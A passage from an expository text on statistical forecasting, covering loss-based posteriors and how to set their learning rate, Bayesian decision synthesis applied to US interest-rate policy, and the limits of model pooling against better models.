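
With the ordinary posterior, revenue falls short of the cautious client's forecast in only 10% of years, although the client had agreed to 25%. The loss-based posterior gives the right quantile without identifying the right model, and cuts the expected loss by 16%. The client with equal costs does better with the ordinary posterior.

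In this calculation, the loss-based posterior concentrates on a mean of 4.8, while average growth is 3.2, so reading it as a belief about average growth would be badly misleading. It ranks parameter values by how well forecasts based on them would have served one client. Because its weights are not probabilities that the parameters are true, Savage's argument for acting on one's own probabilities no longer applies to it directly.

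#### Setting the scale

Unlike Bayes's rule, the loss-based posterior requires a choice of ω, and for a given ω the units of the loss determine how quickly the data outweigh the prior. With squared-error loss, a flat prior and five years of growth data, the loss-based posterior for average growth is normal with variance 1/(10ω). If ω is 1 and the office measures growth in percentage points, the posterior standard deviation is 0.3 points. If it records 3% as 0.03 and keeps ω at 1, the standard deviation is 32 points. If annual growth is normal with a known standard deviation of 2 points, the ordinary posterior has a standard deviation of 0.9 points, which corresponds to ω = 1/8 when growth is measured in percentage points.

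*Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026) reviews several ways of choosing ω. In 2019, Lyddon and coauthors proposed choosing ω so that the posterior is as sharp as a bootstrap distribution, which comes from re-estimating the parameters many times with randomly reweighted data. The same year, Nicholas Syring and Ryan Martin proposed adjusting ω by repeated simulation until posterior intervals cover the target at their stated rate. A 2024 method also uses a bootstrap and, according to the 2026 paper, may be numerically unstable. All three methods set ω from the frequentist behaviour of an estimate, so a Bayesian who adopts them reintroduces repeated sampling.

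The choice of ω matters most when the data record is short. As data accumulate, the posterior narrows around the same parameter value for any fixed ω, so the office in the example would end up forecasting 3.0 whichever value it chose.

### Weighting models by their decisions

A model can forecast well and still lead to poor decisions. Decision synthesis therefore weights models partly by the results of the decisions they recommend.

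The idea grew out of work on combining forecasts. In *A Conversation with Mike West* (2025), the statistician Mike West recalls a Bank of England group that let model weights depend on the outcome being forecast, because one model may predict better when inflation is high and another when it is low. West saw that his 1980s work on combining expert opinions could almost justify the technique. This led to Bayesian predictive synthesis, which treats each model's predictive density as evidence and combines these densities into one predictive distribution through a "synthesis function". Emily Tallman and West added the decision problem in *Bayesian Predictive Decision Synthesis* (2022). In a constructed example with a control currently set at 1.00, the recommended setting was 1.09 under model averaging and 1.02 under decision synthesis.

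Chernis, Koop and colleagues (2024), in *Decision Synthesis in Monetary Policy*, apply the method to US interest rates. For a possible decision x, such as a path of interest rates, the combined density of the outcome y is

f(y | x) ∝ Σⱼ πⱼ(x) exp[ τ(x)′ sⱼ(y, xⱼ) ] pⱼ(y | x).

The forecaster builds it in five steps.

1. Find the decision xⱼ that would be best if model j were the only one.
2. Choose a score sⱼ(y, xⱼ) that measures how good it would be to have made that decision if the outcome were y. The score can have several parts, such as inflation and growth at different horizons.
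3. Set initial weights πⱼ(x) from past performance and from how plausible model j makes the decision x.
4. Choose a target for the expected score slightly above what the initial mixture gives, and find the tilt τ that reaches it while changing the mixture as little as possible. This is the entropic tilting that Lewis and Whiteman tried in Iowa, with a target for the future in place of past errors.
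5. Choose the x with the highest expected utility under the tilted mixture.

Suppose two models have forecast equally well, so each starts with a weight of 50%, and their decisions are certain to score 0.8 and 0.6. The initial expected score is 0.70. Raising it to 0.71 requires τ = 1.0 and moves the weights to 55% and 45%.

#### Interest rates since 1992

Chernis and colleagues used two VARs. The smaller contains output, prices and the interest rate, and the larger adds investment, share prices and a credit spread. They gave a fixed initial weight of 10% to a deliberately wide baseline distribution, as a fallback for times when both VARs fail. Each quarter from 1992, the method recommended a path of interest rates for the next eight quarters. The utility function penalised squared deviations of inflation from 2% and growth from 2.5%, and squared changes in the interest rate. The method gave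 older evidence about each model less weight, with the weight falling by about half after three and a half years.

Model averaging put virtually all its weight on the larger VAR once the 2008 financial crisis began, whereas decision synthesis put most of its weight on the smaller one from 1997 to 2017. Their recommendations differed most around the crisis. Model averaging recommended huge immediate cuts in interest rates and then repeatedly recommended increases. Decision synthesis recommended cutting somewhat faster than the Federal Reserve did and, from 2010, a path close to the actual one. After 2014 the two methods mostly agreed with each other, recommending cuts while the Federal Reserve was raising rates.

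Chernis and colleagues find the new recommendations more sensible and less extreme. They also report higher expected utility than under model averaging in almost every quarter, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Each method's expected utility comes from its own predictive distribution, and nobody can observe what would have happened to inflation if the Federal Reserve had followed either method. They acknowledge that closeness to its actual decisions does not prove quality either. They attribute only a small change in the model weights to the tilt, so much of the difference from model averaging came from giving older evidence less weight and from checking whether each model made the proposed interest rates plausible.

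A deeper problem is that the tilt changes the probabilities of outcomes as well as the weights of models. Suppose a model gives inflation an equal chance of being 2% or 6%, and the score is 1 for the target of 2% and 0 for 6%. With τ = 0.2, the chance of hitting the target rises from 50% to 55% only because the policymaker wants to hit it. Savage's theory separates beliefs from preferences to prevent this. Chernis and colleagues keep the tilt modest, and report that the effective sample size stayed between 90% and 95% until the pandemic. But in the two-outcome example, an effective sample size of 90% allows the chance of hitting the target to rise from 50% to 67%. Their inflation forecasts were narrower than those of model averaging, partly because the score rewards avoiding extreme inflation. Narrower forecasts are a step in the wrong direction for an institution worried about the tails,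 unless they prove well calibrated.

*Predictive Decision Synthesis for Portfolios* (2024) applies the method to investment, where the decision hardly affects the outcome and one can see what each model's advice would have earned. In *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy*, Adrian, Luciani and colleagues (2026) combine a baseline forecast of growth and inflation with separate scenarios, reweighting one large set of simulated futures to represent each. Other recent work deals only with forecasting. *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026) covers inflation surveys in which forecasters take part irregularly. *Outcome-dependent density combination by mixture Bayesian predictive synthesis* (2026) returns to weights that depend on the outcome and includes a version that also corrects each model's bias.

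### Overfitting, other users and better models

All these methods learn from past performance, and economic records are short. Entropic tilting hardly improved the later Iowa forecasts, and Amisano and Geweke's optimised weights did worse than equal weights. A short record is a bigger problem for a cautious client, because the losses that matter most to that client are rare. If growth really is normal and an office needs its 0.10 quantile, the usual large-sample formulas imply that estimating it from the client's losses alone takes about 1.6 times as many years of data as estimating it from the mean and standard deviation, for the same precision. With 30 years of data and a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error is 0.62 points using the losses alone and 0.49 using the mean and standard deviation. This loss of precision comes from ignoring a correct likelihood. It is worth accepting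 when the model is as wrong as the single normal in the crisis example, where the ordinary forecast was 1.6 points too low and more data would not correct it.

Forecasts trained on one client's loss are also hard to share. Remote clients need a distribution that suits any loss function, and the table for the two clients shows what happens when the distribution has already been fitted to another client's loss. An office serving ten loss ratios, as Iowa's institute did, would need ten posteriors, and their quantiles might cross, so that a more cautious client received a higher forecast. Pools partly avoid this because the log score is not tied to any one client's loss, but as Patton's examples showed, it can favour a distribution that is poor in the tail a client cares about.

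A sceptic could object that the effort spent on all of these methods would be better spent on the model, and one of Geweke and Amisano's own examples supports this. In it, the outcome is normal with standard deviation 1, and its mean is 1 if the previous outcome was positive and −1 if it was negative. Two models treat the outcomes as unrelated over time. One restricts the mean to 1 or more, and the other to −1 or less.

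| | Log score per observation | Density compared with a single model |
|---|---|---|
| Either model alone | −1.974 | |
| Best pool of the two | −1.866 | 11% higher |
| Mixture, with all parameters estimated together | −1.756 | 24% higher |
| True process | −1.419 | 74% higher |

Pooling recovers about a fifth of the gap between a single model and the truth. Re-estimating the two models jointly as a mixture recovers about two fifths, and closing the rest of the gap requires a model that accounts for the previous outcome. Geweke and Amisano show that the best pool's score is in general a lower bound on what the mixture can achieve, so a large gain from pooling is also evidence that a better model exists. Sims draws a similar lesson from extreme odds. In the macroeconomic application, the better model would probably include stochastic volatility, which a pool of constant-variance models can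 imitate only in part, by mixing distributions with different centres and widths.

Better models take time to find, and Iowa's panel has to publish by 15 December. Geweke and Amisano recommend using pools in the meantime, and an equally weighted pool takes almost no extra work once the models are running.
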